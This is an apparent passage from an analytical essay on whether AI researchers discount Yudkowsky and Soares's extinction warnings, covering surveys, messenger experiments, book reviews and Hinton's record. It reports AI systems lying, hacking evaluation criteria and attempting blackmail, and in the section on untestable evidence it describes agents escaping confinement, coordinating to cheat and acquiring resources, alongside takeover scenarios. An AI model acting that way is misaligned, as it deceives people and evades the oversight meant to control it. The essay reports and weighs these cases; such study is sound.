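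Field asked respondents how well they knew several technical terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. It is essential to the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous whatever it wanted. Of those who answered, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Only 8% were that familiar with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Most researchers, then, have probably not studied Yudkowsky's ideas and then discounted them because of his career. They may still have decided not to read him because of his reputation, which would also be a kind of discount.

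People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. The few safety researchers in the sample were more familiar with the ideas and much more worried, so they may account for part of the correlation.

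The survey also included a small randomised experiment. Each participant read one of four pieces: an excerpt from Russell, an essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, an extract from *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* news story that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the four groups, but only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per group. Participants found Russell's piece the most convincing, as expected from the second premise, but his argument also differed from the others. One participant complained that a reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", much as Gates and Burns's readers had.

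### Researchers' own estimates of the risk

Many researchers who dislike alarmism still think that AI could be catastrophic. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 people did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025, reports their answers. Nearly all respondents estimated the chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would turn out extremely badly for humanity in the long run. Each participant also answered one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

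| Outcome | Median estimate | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly, for example through human extinction | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

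The third outcome is narrower than the second, so its probability cannot be higher, yet the group that estimated it gave a higher median than the group that estimated the second. The figures are only a rough guide to what researchers believe. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 its *FAQ* listed the results as coming soon, but they do not seem to have appeared. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and still used the 2023 answers for comparison.

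More recent surveys have used broader panels and different definitions of disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. They counted a million deaths or $100 billion of financial losses as catastrophic, so their answers are little evidence about the risk of extinction.

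Some researchers objected to AI Impacts' survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and he wanted careful risk analysis instead. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would come about.

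Dietterich's objection applies most clearly to the question in the first row of the table. The other three questions did not state the assumption, yet they produced similar answers. AI Impacts also reports the same 5% median among people who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines, so a large turnout of people already worried about AI did not push the median up. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because someone who writes 5% without imagining any particular course of events may mean only that the outcome is unlikely but not absurd.

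Wording also explains an apparent conflict with another large survey, in which researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that about 3% named existential risk and about 11% named malicious use, and presents this as a corrective to media hype. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening.

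Dietterich disliked the assumption that someone builds the machine, but Yudkowsky and Soares also make it, so their forecast is easier to compare with the researchers' estimates. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, while Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of one. If this researcher gave their warning a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as for the discerning speaker in the earlier example, the estimate would rise to about 14%. Reaching 95% would take evidence with a ratio of 361. Researchers can therefore consider the two men quite credible and still reject their conclusion, so the rejection alone does not show that researchers discount them.

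AI Impacts also asked 671 of the researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues report that 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". This is fairly direct evidence for the first premise, that audiences judge a warning partly by the speaker's standing, because a majority thought that worried people tend not to understand the research. But the question did not specify whose concerns, and many respondents probably had the general public in mind.

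The researchers were more sympathetic to Russell's argument that advanced AI will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Some 41% called this a very important problem, and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field. Yudkowsky and Soares have a very similar worry, so researchers do not reject their basic idea, although most did not think the problem more valuable to work on now than others. No comparison group read the same argument under a different name, so the results do not show whether Russell's name affected the answers.

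Seniority seems to affect researchers' interest in AI safety more than their estimates of the risk. Hobbhahn found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors. He thought they might be protecting the field their status depended on, have seen too many waves of hype, or have less reason to listen to someone so junior. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* also found researchers with five years' experience or less more sympathetic to alignment research. But in the 2023 survey, seniority made little difference to the probability researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome.

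### Experiments that vary the messenger

Experiments on the public have come closer to isolating the effect of the speaker. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to five groups. Four groups read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist that described AI as either good or bad for the environment, and the fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

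| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures show the change relative to the group that read nothing. The message had a large effect, but who it came from made almost no difference. Of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger significantly affected only one, people's preference for refrigerators that use AI. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

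This is weaker evidence against a discount than it looks, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both messages relied on scientific authority. The experiment may show that relying on scientists' authority works about as well as having it, which would count against the fourth premise, that nothing can make up for the lack of current research. It does not show how people would respond to a speaker whom scientists disputed.

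Appeals to expert opinion can also backfire. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, one such appeal led members of the public to lower their estimates of the risk. A reader said this was probably because the appeal implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, less than many people had assumed. The same reader suggested testing named experts with more extreme views, such as Hinton, Bengio and the sceptic Yann LeCun, which would be close to a name-swap experiment on the public.

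Other studies of the public do not separate the effect of the source from the effect of the content. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study in which 500 Americans and Dutch people read or watched news items about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI then rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. *AI X-risk in the News* found larger increases in concern after items from *The Economist* and CNN than after items from Fox News, and suggested that reputable outlets may be more persuasive. But the items differed between outlets, so their content may explain the result.

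In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people, varying only the message. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Members of the public seldom know or care whether a speaker has published machine-learning research. If they too respond badly to talk of extinction, researchers may dislike it for reasons unrelated to the speaker's credentials.

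Findings about the public may not apply to researchers, to whom a speaker's credentials could matter either less or more. Researchers can check technical claims themselves, so they have less need to rely on the speaker. But they also know much better who has done important work in their field, so they will notice a missing research record that most of the public would overlook. The comparison between a scientist and a journalist does not account for either difference.

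The closest thing to a test of whether the messenger matters to researchers themselves was unplanned. When Katja Grace of AI Impacts sent out the 2022 survey, she varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, using combinations of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts and none at all. AI Impacts reports in a footnote to its FAQ that the response rate was 8% to 9% for every combination of logos, and that the affiliations made no systematic difference either. Grace was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time and does not regard this as a careful experiment. MIRI's name evidently did not put many researchers off, but the invitation asked only for about 15 minutes of their time and did not mention risk.

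## How the 2025 book was received

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought Yudkowsky and Soares many readers who knew nothing about their careers. MIRI reported that the book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and that Audible and *The New Yorker* named it among the year's best. In the post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien listed Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Bengio among those who had praised the book, and said a congressman had held up a copy in Congress. One MIRI employee conceded that the book had made less visible impact so far than *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author was Kokotajlo, but expected the book's influence to grow.

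The publicity presented both men as technical people. Penguin calls them "two pioneering researchers in the field" on its page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A *Fortune* article, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), identifies Soares by a job he held before joining MIRI in 2014. Someone who read only these descriptions would not suspect that neither man had a record in deep learning.

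### What the endorsements add

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries praise from more than 20 people, including the geneticist George Church, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and several former national security officials. Few of them endorse the book's central forecast, but Jon Wolfsthal, who advised President Obama on nuclear security, wrote that it makes a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told readers they need not agree with the book's prediction or prescriptions. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but acknowledged that this might be a failure of imagination.

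Bengio's endorsement matters most for the authors' standing among researchers, because he has the deep-learning record that they lack. In the endorsement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Bengio wrote that exploring these possibilities helps to bring out risks and questions that society must not overlook, but he did not say that the possibilities were likely. Church and Bernanke are eminent in other fields, so their praise shows that intelligent people new to the subject found the book clear and serious, but it is little evidence of whether a neural network will acquire dangerous goals. The former officials have spent their careers deciding which threats deserve a government's attention. That experience is more relevant to the proposed halt than to the forecast.

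These endorsements are also a selected sample, because MIRI sent out advance copies and printed the favourable responses. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* acknowledges that not every reader was enthusiastic, and that many people in Congress and the executive branch declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Some endorsers, such as Tegmark, Selman (a computer scientist at Cornell) and Kokotajlo, had already said publicly that they were worried about AI. Their support therefore added little new information, whereas Bernanke's endorsement surprised even MIRI.

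The philosopher Huw Price saw Yudkowsky and Soares's distance from the AI industry as a point in their favor. He wrote on the book's website that people often dismiss warnings about AI as advertising, but that these two do not come from AI companies and were writing about the risks before the industry existed in its present form. Price was vouching for their trustworthiness, but a machine-learning researcher might cite the same distance as a reason to doubt their expertise.

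MIRI has also long appealed to the authority of others in its own writing. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject written for MIRI, points out that the three most cited living AI scientists, Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, signed a statement calling extinction from AI a global priority. It also quotes Hinton's estimates of the risk, which were 10% within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. A listener who started at 50% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 199 to reach 99.5%. Hinton's authority therefore supports the claim that the danger is serious, but adds very little support for the claim that it is almost certain.

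Still, other people's authority seems to help advocates get a hearing. *Today might be my last birthday*, whose writer campaigns for governments to intervene, lists the book's endorsements among the things that have made it much easier to get people's attention, along with the extinction statement and Hinton's Nobel Prize.

### Favourable reviews

Several of the most favorable reviewers did not share the authors' certainty. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has also done safety research at OpenAI, reviewed a draft in a blog post titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He recalled that around 2008 he had agreed with most of his computer-science colleagues that Yudkowsky's worries were comically premature. He changed his mind partly because neural networks turned out to be far more capable than he had expected. They had also begun to do things Yudkowsky had warned about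 decades earlier, such as lying to people in pursuit of a goal and hacking the criteria used to evaluate them.

Aaronson was still unsure whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the way the argument requires. He also suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow a machine that tried to cover the Earth in self-replicating nanotechnology within days. Even so, he thought that anyone who agreed with a quarter of the book should want governments to be more cautious. In the comments on his post, he compared listing Yudkowsky's mistakes about AI to nitpicking what Churchill got wrong about German rearmament. He said his own mistake was to go along with his colleagues, whose credentials in computer science were much better than Yudkowsky's.

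Mowshowitz called the book excellent but would insert "probably" before "everyone dies". He considers 98% confidence in extinction extreme, though much less absurd than 2%. He also quotes commentator Matthew Yglesias, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent but agrees that releasing one at the current level of understanding would be profoundly dangerous. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, disagrees strongly with Yudkowsky but thinks the reasons he is wrong are subtle. Shear hopes that anyone who finds them obvious is not building AI.

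### Missing or untestable evidence

The most detailed attack on the book's evidence was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They founded Mechanize, an AI company that the proposed halt might put out of business, and they began by noting that critics accuse them of working to destroy the world. Their interest in the outcome is a reason for caution, but readers can check their argument without trusting them.

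Barnett and colleagues start with the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, yet it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to be helpful will similarly leave it with strange preferences that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every value in the network directly, so it should control the result much more closely. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

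Barnett and colleagues then turn to the book's online supplement, a large collection of answers to objections. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as signs that AIs have alien drives, including Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail and an episode in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices, so these cases fit a theory of human drives at least as well.

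Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation of present models could count against the book. The supplement explains that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could reason like this about anybody. They say a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

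The supplement's point about friendliness is correct but limited. If companies train every model to be friendly, a dangerous model and a safe one will behave much alike, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. For the same reason, friendliness doesn't support the book either, and its authors need other evidence that the models' underlying goals are bad. One defender of the book replied that falsifiability is symmetric, because if two theories predict the same behaviour up to the moment of superintelligence, neither side can test its theory against the other's. The defender added that people who forecast doom had made many testable predictions that set them apart from those who expected AI to remain a passive tool. A MIRI employee likewise argued that deception and hacking, which MIRI had predicted for years, were now appearing.

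In their anniversary post, Yudkowsky and colleagues add evidence from 2026, describing how AI agents escaped confinement within OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, after large groups of them had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents make it harder to argue that current training reliably keeps capable agents within bounds. They do not show whether the agents' drives are alien or human, since people also cheat on tests and cover for one another.

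The incidents persuaded at least one reader who had not been convinced by the same warning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones for the first time* says its writer had found the book distinctly underwhelming and had come to prefer more moderate accounts of the danger.

Other reviewers thought good evidence existed but the authors had neglected it. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, agreed that the world needed a warning but complained that the book makes too little use of a growing body of experiments in which many of the authors' fears have begun to come true. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses disappointment that the book lacks a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and why experts worry about them. The makers of a 40-minute video about the book changed its scenario, in which an AI named Sable reasons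 in raw numbers instead of words. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that they made many of the changes to bring Sable closer to existing systems.

A commenter on Hashim's review replied that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages, and that the supplement discusses much more of the recent empirical work. That is a fair defence of the authors' knowledge but a weaker defence of the book, because few people who buy it are likely to read the supplement too. The reviewer who wrote *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* for The Argument did consult the supplement, and found it exasperating to have to search there for missing steps in the reasoning.

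### An argument from before deep learning

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025, made the strongest case that the authors have failed to learn from deep learning. Collier is worried about superintelligence herself and credits Yudkowsky with founding the field of AI safety. But she complains that roughly the first two-thirds of the book repeats a story he had largely worked out between 2005 and 2008, when he expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand and saw little promise in neural networks. He has since admitted he was wrong about neural networks, but he has not changed his conclusion.

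Collier's example is the book's claim that AIs are "grown, not crafted". The book argues that because engineers train networks without fully understanding them, they cannot put human values in by hand, and the AI will end up with alien ones. But in 2006 Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion about AIs that engineers *would* craft, because he thought a machine's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. Collier reasons that if this older argument is sound, it hardly matters how people build the earlier, weaker systems, and it is unclear why the book devotes a chapter to it. She adds that growing AIs from human writing might even make their values more human.

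A MIRI employee answered that Yudkowsky's view never depended crucially on the choice between deep learning and older methods. The employee said Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how someone would build a superintelligence, and thought one would be very hard to make safe even if its makers understood every part. Deep learning, the employee added, has made the problem worse by removing that understanding. The employee compared Yudkowsky's forecasts to predicting that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat its opponent, which is easy even though nobody can predict the position halfway through the game.

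This reply explains how Yudkowsky could be wrong about neural networks and still keep his conclusion. But it relies mostly on the claim that almost any superintelligence would be lethal, no matter how people built it. A critic in the same discussion objected that nobody can establish this without some assumptions about how the technology works. Another pointed out that the book predicts the death of everyone on Earth, which is a much narrower claim than saying superintelligence will be hard to make safe.

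Collier thinks the older story also depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI below human level to AI far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity will get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, she argues, engineers will have many chances to learn from systems that are dangerous but not yet unstoppable. Yudkowsky told her he does not believe his arguments require a fast takeoff, and she disagreed. Barnett and colleagues make the same objection. They expect AIs to pass through a stage where, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a parable in which people try to enslave young dragons, which will roast their masters once mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, whereas companies have already made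 successive language models much easier to control.

*IABIED: Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* makes a related complaint about the research that Yudkowsky and Soares favour. It suggests that the book calls for more advances like *Logical Induction*, MIRI's 2016 paper on pricing mathematical statements as shares, and guesses that such work is marginal to AI. The reviewer also rejects the book's comparison of today's safety researchers to alchemists, because safety researchers, unlike alchemists, do not fail consistently.

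### Certainty and style

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, found the book's prose persuasive but thought its authors had not earned their confidence. He asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. He takes the supplement into account on all three:

| Open question | Kraus's doubt | Reply in the supplement |
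|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | Weaker AIs might help to solve it | People cannot tell which proposed solutions are right |
| Would a misaligned AI win? | Better security, monitoring and rival AIs might stop it | The rival AIs would side with one another and exclude humans |
| What happens first? | Visible harm might lead governments to act | Humanity does not respond well to shocks |

On the third question, Kraus observes that the company in the story barely tests Sable for safety, even though Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote. Later in the story, nobody suspects that an AI caused a terrible plague. Kraus calls these assumptions unrealistic, and thinks that justifying the claim that humanity responds badly to shocks would take another book.

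Simple arithmetic shows why three open questions are a problem for someone who is nearly certain. Suppose extinction requires all three answers to go the authors' way, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, given the ones before it:

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%*

To reach 99.5%, each would need a probability of about 99.8%. But a 73% risk would still be appalling, and Kraus himself warns sceptics that it is far too early to declare victory.

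The reviewer in The Argument reached a similar view by identifying two premises that the book relies on but barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals, and the other is that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer was unsure both before and after reading the book whether people could shape an AI's wants well enough to survive, but still thought no company should be trying to build a superintelligence.

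The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The comparison with chess only partly answers this, because the forecast was wrong about the outcome as well as the date. But the reviewer concedes that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom, "and still be right".

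Hashim objected mainly to the writing, which he called "unbearably smug". He thought the flourishes made the authors seem less competent, a serious fault when they want governments to threaten to bomb data centres that break a treaty. He noted that every international agreement rests implicitly on the possibility of force, and that the authors could have said so less shockingly.

Soares defends speaking plainly about extinction in the supplement's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He argues that people notice when a speaker hides their real concern behind a milder one, and trust the speaker less for it. He also argues that rules about deepfakes or job losses would not prevent a superintelligence, and that there may be no time to introduce the public to the subject gradually. He says officials in Washington have responded better to frank conversation than to talk of lesser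 harms. Hobbhahn, however, found that academics took him less seriously when he opened with extinction. Both men may be right about their own audiences. Soares admits that he and Yudkowsky have no expertise in politics.

### How often reviewers cite credentials

The next table shows which objections appear in 11 of these reviews. The last column separates complaints about style from complaints about certainty.

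| Reviewer | Credentials | Missing or untestable evidence | Unchanged since before deep learning | Style or certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collier | | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Kraus | | Yes | | Certainty |
| Barnett and colleagues | | Yes | Yes | Style |
| The Argument | | Yes | | Both |
| Transformer (Hashim) | | Yes | | Style |
| The Guardian | | | | Certainty |
| *IABIED: Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* | | | Yes | Certainty |
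| *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | | Yes | | |
| Aaronson | | | | Certainty |
| Mowshowitz | | | | Certainty |
| A lay reviewer | Yes | Yes | | Certainty |
| **Total** | **1** | **7** | **3** | **10** |

Only the lay reviewer, who has no expertise in AI, cites the authors' credentials as a reason for doubt. The reviewer writes that Yudkowsky and Soares are not machine-learning researchers, do not work on frontier language models and take no part in the experiments used to train and evaluate them. The reviewer thinks that many of the book's strongest claims are therefore armchair reasoning, though this does not make them false. The reviewer also accuses the authors of using experts selectively, by citing famous scientists who share their fears while dismissing most of the field as reckless or naive.

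In the debate over Collier's review, one critic said that Yudkowsky has no training, research experience or engineering experience in deep learning, and asked for an example of a prominent deep-learning expert who had vouched for his technical competence. The critic argued that Hinton did not count, because he had agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger without saying whether Yudkowsky understands the technology. A MIRI employee replied that one can find credentialed people who will say almost anything, including that vaccines cause autism, and that a fair reader should look at the balance of expert opinion. The employee said that experts are divided and that many respected ones consider Yudkowsky worth listening to. This does not refute the critic's distinction, since a scientist can share Yudkowsky's conclusion and still think poorly of his grasp of neural networks. But Richard Korzekwa,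 who helped to launch the book, says its authors do not ask anyone to believe them on authority.

None of the 11 reviewers criticizes the authors for having stopped technical research. The Argument's reviewer mentions that Yudkowsky was once an AI researcher but draws no conclusion from it. Even the lay reviewer objects to the kind of work the two men did and to their distance from current models, and both objections would apply equally if the men were still proving theorems at MIRI.

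The sample, however, is a poor guide to what machine-learning researchers think. Aaronson and the founders of Mechanize come closest to being such researchers, and most of the other reviewers are writers. A reviewer without a research record would also look inconsistent criticizing the authors for lacking one. Collier opens her review by saying she is not the most qualified person to judge the book.

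The reasons reviewers give may not be their real ones, either. Many consider it bad manners, or bad reasoning, to attack the person instead of the argument. The Argument's reviewer explicitly set aside discussion of Yudkowsky as a person, on the grounds that only the truth of his claim matters. The lay reviewer worried that it was *ad hominem* to mention the hostility to experts among Yudkowsky's followers, but could not ignore it completely. Other reviewers may have had the same thought and left it out.

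A mistaken objection can also suggest that the critic has another motive. According to Mowshowitz, the *New York Times* reviewer complained that the book never defines superintelligence, although it defines it on page 4. The reviewer may have disliked the book for other reasons and chosen a convenient criticism, or may have read it carelessly.

Complaints about evidence are the hardest to interpret because they overlap with complaints about credentials. People who run experiments on current models usually have results to show, while people who don't must rely on parables or other researchers' results. A reviewer who asks for data might be politely discounting the authors because of their credentials, or might accept their argument if they supplied the data. The reviews may also leave out researchers who dismissed the book because of who wrote it and never opened it.

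## Whether a deep-learning record protects a warning from dismissal

Hinton has the research record that Yudkowsky and Soares lack, but he has added little to it since he left Google in 2023. If audiences mainly care whether a speaker has a record, they should take his warnings much more seriously than Yudkowsky's. If they mainly care whether the record is recent, they should discount both Hinton and Yudkowsky and listen to Bengio, who still publishes technical work.

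### Hinton after Google

Hinton is open about having stopped technical work, and anyone who thinks expertise must be current could cite his own statements against him. At 75 he told Lazarus, in an interview for *The Spectator*, that technical work was getting harder because he had to remember "all sorts of fine details". At 77 he told Zhao (2025) that he was a bit old for further research and that his mission was to warn people about the risks of AI. He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett much the same in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed.

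He also does not claim to know what to do. In May 2023, MIT Sloan reported, he said he wished he had a simple solution to push but did not. He told Lazarus there was no chance of a pause, because China would carry on if the West stopped. Even so, he has since signed several appeals for governments to act.

Hinton's estimates of the danger vary. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) gives the same figure for societal collapse, a different outcome, and adds that Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". On 21 October, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him saying he was "not a doomer" and reported that he saw a 1% chance that AI would destroy humanity. Three weeks later, *Nobelprisvindende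 professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) reported that he would warn an informal European Council summit about superintelligence, under a headline saying he predicted everyone's death in three years.

Hinton's reputation wins him headlines but evidently gives him little control over them. He is also an awkward authority to cite, because an advocate can quote him putting the chance of disaster at 1% or at more than 50%. Even at 10%, the odds would be 11 times as high as at 1%, so a listener who trusted him completely would still not know how worried to be.

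### Replies from other researchers

Of the critics, LeCun has the credentials closest to Hinton's and Bengio's, because he shared the Turing Award with them and led AI research at Meta. In 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported. He meant that people expect an intelligent machine to want power because humans do. TechSpot reported that he also called the alleged threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a machine needs no human ambition to be dangerous, since control of resources helps with almost any goal. LeCun's first remark is an argument that anyone could make or answer, whatever their career.

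The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* reports that LeCun posted on Facebook in October 2023 to ask experts who did not believe in the extinction risk to speak up, and that Bengio argued with him online. Bengio feared that bad actors would misuse very powerful systems, or that an AI's drive to preserve itself would come to threaten people. Bengio was running a large research group at the time, but LeCun disagreed with him as firmly as with Hinton. The comparison is weak evidence about whether recent technical work matters, however, because Hinton had left Google only five months earlier.

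When three such eminent people disagree, a layperson who relies on credentials learns surprisingly little. Suppose each of them is like the discerning speaker in the earlier example, so that two independent warnings would raise a listener's probability from 10% to 50%. A speaker like this stays unworried 10% of the time if the danger is real and 70% of the time if it is not, so LeCun's disagreement divides the odds by 7:

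*odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 3 × (1 ÷ 7) = 1 ÷ 7, or a probability of 12.5%*

The listener ends up almost where they started. Hinton's record therefore helps him most with people who have not heard of LeCun.

Margaret Mitchell, who had helped to lead Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after 2020, when the company ousted her colleague Timnit Gebru, who studied the harms of language models. Mitchell thought he was passing over discrimination, hate speech and other present harms to worry about more distant ones. She was questioning his priorities and his record of speaking up, not his understanding of neural networks.

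Jensen Huang, a critic from outside research, runs Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading AI models. When the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein put Hinton's estimate to him in September 2026, Huang replied that it rested on neither science nor research, adding, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang also called such talk irresponsible. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

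Huang is right that a Turing Award does not make a guess a measurement, and Hinton admits that he is guessing. But in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), Huang himself puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. That figure has no better scientific basis than Hinton's, and it is more extreme than anything Yudkowsky has said. Someone who gives an event odds of zero cannot consistently change their mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

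### The forecast about radiologists

Huang also told Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. As an example, he cited Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to The New Republic, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down.

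Both deadlines have now passed. Eight years after the forecast, a radiologist in training wrote in The New Republic that the field faced its largest staff shortage ever, with some centres months behind on scans. The writer knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Fortune (2026) used the episode to suggest that current warnings about AI and jobs may also be oversold.

Hinton has conceded that his prediction about AI replacing radiologists was partly wrong. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnieEurope, *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*). He has also said that he knew little about the job. His model of a radiologist was a former student who disliked people and spent his days interpreting scans. He also assumed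 that faster work would mean fewer radiologists, but in practice it led doctors to order more scans.

Gans, an economist who heard Hinton speak in 2016, found his prediction about image analysis compelling. But when Gans and his colleagues looked into what radiologists do, they concluded that Hinton's advice did not obviously follow from the prediction. Somebody still has to judge when to overrule the machine, for example when it lacks relevant information. Radiologists may or may not be the best people to do that, and expertise in neural networks is not enough to determine whether they are.

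In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) argues that Hinton understood neural networks but not radiologists' work, and that people who warn of extinction make the same mistake on a larger scale. A catastrophe usually involves a long chain of causes in different fields, and an expert on one cause may know nothing about the others. American air-crash investigators send teams of varied specialists for this reason. Cantrill prefers a report by the research organisation RAND, which consulted 11 specialists on biotechnology, nuclear weapons, climate change and risk analysis, and deliberately left out AI experts.

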